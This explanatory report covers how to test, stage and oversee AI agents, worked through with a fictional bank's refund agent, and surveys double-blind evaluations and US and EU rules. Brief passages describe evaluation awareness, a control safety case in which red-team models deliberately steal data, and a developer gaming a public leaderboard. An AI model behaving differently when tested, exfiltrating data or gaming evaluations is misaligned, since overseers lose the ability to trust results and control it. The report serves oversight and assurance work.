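| Small refunds (two months) | Issue refunds up to $50 alone | Under 1% wrong in a random daily sample of 50, and no serious incident |
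| Full limit | Issue refunds up to $200 alone | The daily sample continues |

The shadow stage is the bank's best protection against unrepresentative tests. It also reduces evaluation awareness, since real requests contain fewer signs of a test.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with autonomy, and a simple calculation supports this. If an agent gets 3% of refunds wrong and staff catch nine mistakes in ten, customers receive a wrong decision 0.3% of the time. Without staff checks, the figure is 3%, so the same agent can be acceptable in the second stage but not in the third. The calculation depends on staff catching nine in ten, though, and people who approve hundreds of correct proposals in a row may stop reading them. The bank therefore plants false proposals among the real ones to measure how many staff catch.

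Two controls limit the damage once the agent acts alone. Every refund waits an hour before the money leaves, so staff can cancel it. A separate program stops all refunds for the rest of the day once the day's total reaches $20,000, about twice the usual amount. Princeton University researchers say that being able to undo an action is especially important when nobody checks it beforehand.

### Record incidents and act on them

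Aviation crews can report mistakes and near misses through a confidential system, and researchers at Princeton University want something similar for agents. They suggest labelling each incident with the property that failed, such as consistency or predictability, so that organisations can compare their experience.

In the bank's second month of small refunds, a customer reports the same charge in two separate chats and gets a $40 refund twice. Both decisions were correct given the information the agent had. The 630 test requests could not have revealed the problem because testers ran each one alone. The bank records a robustness failure, makes pending refunds visible to the agent and adds pairs of simultaneous requests to its tests.

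It had also decided in advance which incidents would lead to the agent losing a permission. A leaked record stops the agent altogether, and three wrong refunds in one daily sample mean staff must approve refunds again. If the true error rate were 1%, a sample of 50 would contain three or more mistakes on only about one day in 70. A manager who had to make up the rule on the day of the incident would be under pressure to keep a popular service running.

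### Retest when something changes

The results apply to the agent the bank tested. A new model, a rewritten prompt, another tool, a changed refund policy or a change in the customers can alter how it behaves. The bank runs the 630-request test, with new requests, after every small change and once a quarter even if nobody has changed anything. A new model has to go through the whole programme.

Half a year later, the provider offers a newer model. It gets only one of 6,300 new invoices wrong, and with the block on unknown accounts in place, the red team fails in all 40 scenarios of a new exercise. The model also meets the other payment marks, but it gets seven of 630 refunds wrong. Such mixed results are plausible, because researchers at Princeton University found that newer models weren't always more reliable. The bank decides to start payments with the new model at the shadow stage and keep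 the old model for refunds. If the provider withdraws the old model before a new one passes, refunds will go back to staff approval.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with one main claim and breaks it into smaller ones that evidence can support. For the refund agent, the main claim might be that accidental mistakes will cost the bank less than $1,800 a day on average. Three smaller claims support it: the agent gets fewer than 1% of decisions wrong, no refund exceeds $200, and about 900 requests arrive each day. Multiplying these figures gives $1,800. The test of 630 requests supports the first claim, an inspection of the refund tool supports the second, and the bank's records support the third.

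Setting out the argument this way makes it easy to see what the $1,800 depends on. The test result supports the first claim only if the grading was right and future requests resemble the tested ones. Fraudsters would send requests unlike the tested ones, so the bank needs a separate argument for fraud. For that, it relies on the daily stop at $20,000, which works however convincing the fraudster's story is.

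*A sketch of an AI control safety case*, published by Korbak, Clymer and colleagues in January 2025, is an example for AI. It argues that a hypothetical agent working inside an AI company will not smuggle out sensitive data. The evidence comes from a red team that builds models to steal data deliberately, and tests them in an imitation of the company's systems with the company's safeguards running. The argument holds only if the red team has brought out the model's full ability to steal, the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test, and the developers are cautious when they extrapolate from the test to the real system. Weak elicitation would undermine the first condition, and an unrealistic test environment would undermine the second. Because the agent is hypothetical, the sketch shows how test results can be used in such an argument but does not show that any real agent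 is safe.

The main criticism of safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias. The people who write one are usually trying to show that the system is safe, and they may stop looking for dangers once they have enough evidence to say so. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case. One exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers, partly because the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

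A bank could easily repeat this mistake after a year of trouble-free refunds. One remedy is to have someone outside the project review all the test results, including the failures, and write the best argument against release.

### Who should run the tests

The team that builds an agent has to test it, because nobody else knows it as well, but the same team wants to see it released. Financial companies commonly handle this conflict with several layers of checking. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company proposes a similar arrangement for AI in a submission to the Financial Stability Board. The system's owner first shows what the system is for, how they tested it and what risk remains. A separate team then challenges the test plan and the pass marks. Internal auditors check that the whole process works, and outside specialists join where the risk justifies it. The company has a commercial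 interest in AI assurance, and its proposal is not the Board's policy, but the division of work would suit the fictional bank well.

AI developers could use a similar arrangement. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests that auditors examine the model, access controls, monitoring and incident response, and check whether the board and the people who approve releases do their jobs. A developer could hire all its auditors as staff or have a chief auditor work with outside experts.

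Outside testers are harder for the builder to influence, though they depend on whoever pays them and gives them access. They can also help organisations that have never tested an AI system. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot in Singapore that began in February 2025 and paired organisations already using generative AI with specialist testing firms.

Whoever runs the tests has to keep some of them secret from the builders. The fictional bank withholds half of its past requests from the team that tunes the agent. But secrecy does not prevent every kind of gaming. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a developer that tried 27 private versions of its models on a public ranking and published the best result. If a company tested 27 agents that all deserved to fail, and each had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance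 that at least one passed would be 75%. A tester therefore needs to know how many versions the company tried, as well as the score of the one it submitted.

### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

An outside evaluator who sends test questions to a developer's servers has to trust the developer not to keep them. If the developer hands over the model instead, it risks losing control of it. On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot meant to avoid both risks. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) call it the first such test of a proprietary model in the "frontier class".

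The pilot used a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory with keys that even the cloud company can't read. The chips also produce a signed fingerprint of the software running on them, which both sides check against the software they agreed to. Google then sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the results and shuts down. If one side wants to hide part of its code, the hidden part may use only approved functions that can't send data out.

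Two organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in this way. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used questions about dangers such as weapons and self-harm from a reserve that no model had ever processed. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, which comes from the non-profit behind the software, the information was divided as follows:

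| | Google DeepMind | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Sees them | Can't see them |
| The test questions | Can't see them | Sees them |
| The model's answers | Can't see them | Sees them |

An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's institute, used only a public model and public questions, so neither side risked revealing anything confidential.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot left some problems unsolved. Removing Google's proprietary code from the system would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody could inspect or restrict to the approved functions. Outsiders can read the source code of the enclave's operating system but can't rebuild it and get an identical copy, which would be the strongest check that nothing has changed. Google's services also sign and verify the fingerprint.

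An enclave is secure only if the cloud company and the chip maker don't work together to break it. In this pilot Google ran the cloud and owned the model under test, so it had more reason to look inside than a neutral cloud company would. Google seems unlikely to act maliciously, but the method is meant to reduce the need to trust the developer. Running the enclave on another company's cloud would make the demonstration more convincing.

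The method also takes a lot of work. In the pilot, most of the effort went into legal agreements, code review and coordination, and the computing overhead was below 5%. The pilot used a small model on a single graphics processor, and Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the largest models will need clusters of machines.

An enclave leaves some problems unsolved. An evaluator would still need to confirm that customers get the same model that Google put into the enclave. Keeping the questions secret also means that fewer people can notice if they are badly written or have wrong answers. The pilot tested a model that answers questions, whereas an agent also needs tools. Because an enclave protects its contents by restricting outgoing messages, the bank's simulated accounts and payment system would have to run inside it too.

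### What current rules and standards ask for

The most recent US commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Companies should have internal controls that cover what their models can do and whether the models stay under control, including a check that models don't break into other systems. An internal team should test those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess them, and a committee of independent board members should oversee the work and make sure the company fixes any problems.

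The accord had no dates until the companies met officials on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they then agreed:

| What each company will do | Due |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
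| Bring minimum internal standards for those controls into effect | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting, which makes this the weakest of the five pledges. A company can also meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract because, as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it self-regulation. The pledges also concern how developers control their own models, so a bank could not rely on them as evidence that its refund agent works.

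NIST publishes standards and guidance that are generally voluntary for companies. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has asked for evidence on how to secure agents, including agents that do harm without anyone attacking them. Researchers at Princeton University replied in March 2026 that the field had no agreed way to measure agent reliability beyond accuracy. They urged NIST to standardise repeated runs, disturbances and confidence checks, and to set out how much reliability different uses require. NIST has practical experience to build on. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports on a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven AI applications for model testing, red-teaming and field testing. The pilot covered AI applications in general rather than autonomous agents.

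The European Union's AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, requires companies that supply high-risk systems to test them before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", similar to the bank's rule of setting pass marks first. The systems must perform consistently throughout their life, cope with errors and faults, and resist manipulation by outsiders. Suppliers must keep monitoring their systems after release and report serious incidents, and organisations that use the systems must assign competent people to oversee them. For most high-risk uses, however, suppliers may assess their own compliance, so the Act provides for less independent assessment than the voluntary American accord does.

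Most of these duties were originally due to apply under the Act from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, so a supplier has to check which date now applies to its system.

Since August 2025, the Act has placed separate binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must evaluate their models, including with adversarial tests, reduce risks that could affect society widely, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply.

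| Source | Who it covers | What it asks for | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Internal controls, internal team, outside auditor, board committee | No |
| NIST guidance | Any organisation that chooses to use it | Good practice in testing and managing risk | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Suppliers and users of systems for listed purposes | Testing against thresholds, robustness, security, oversight, incident reports | Yes, once the duties apply |
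| EU AI Act, most capable models | Developers of those models | Model evaluation, adversarial testing, incident reports, security | Yes |

The fictional bank's agent would probably not count as high-risk even in Europe. The Act lists systems that judge whether a person is creditworthy, but not ones that refund a fee or pay an invoice. Another EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, requires banks to test their computer systems, and the more important banks must arrange realistic attacks on their live systems at least every three years. Neither law sets a maximum error rate for a refund agent, so the bank would have to choose its own pass marks.
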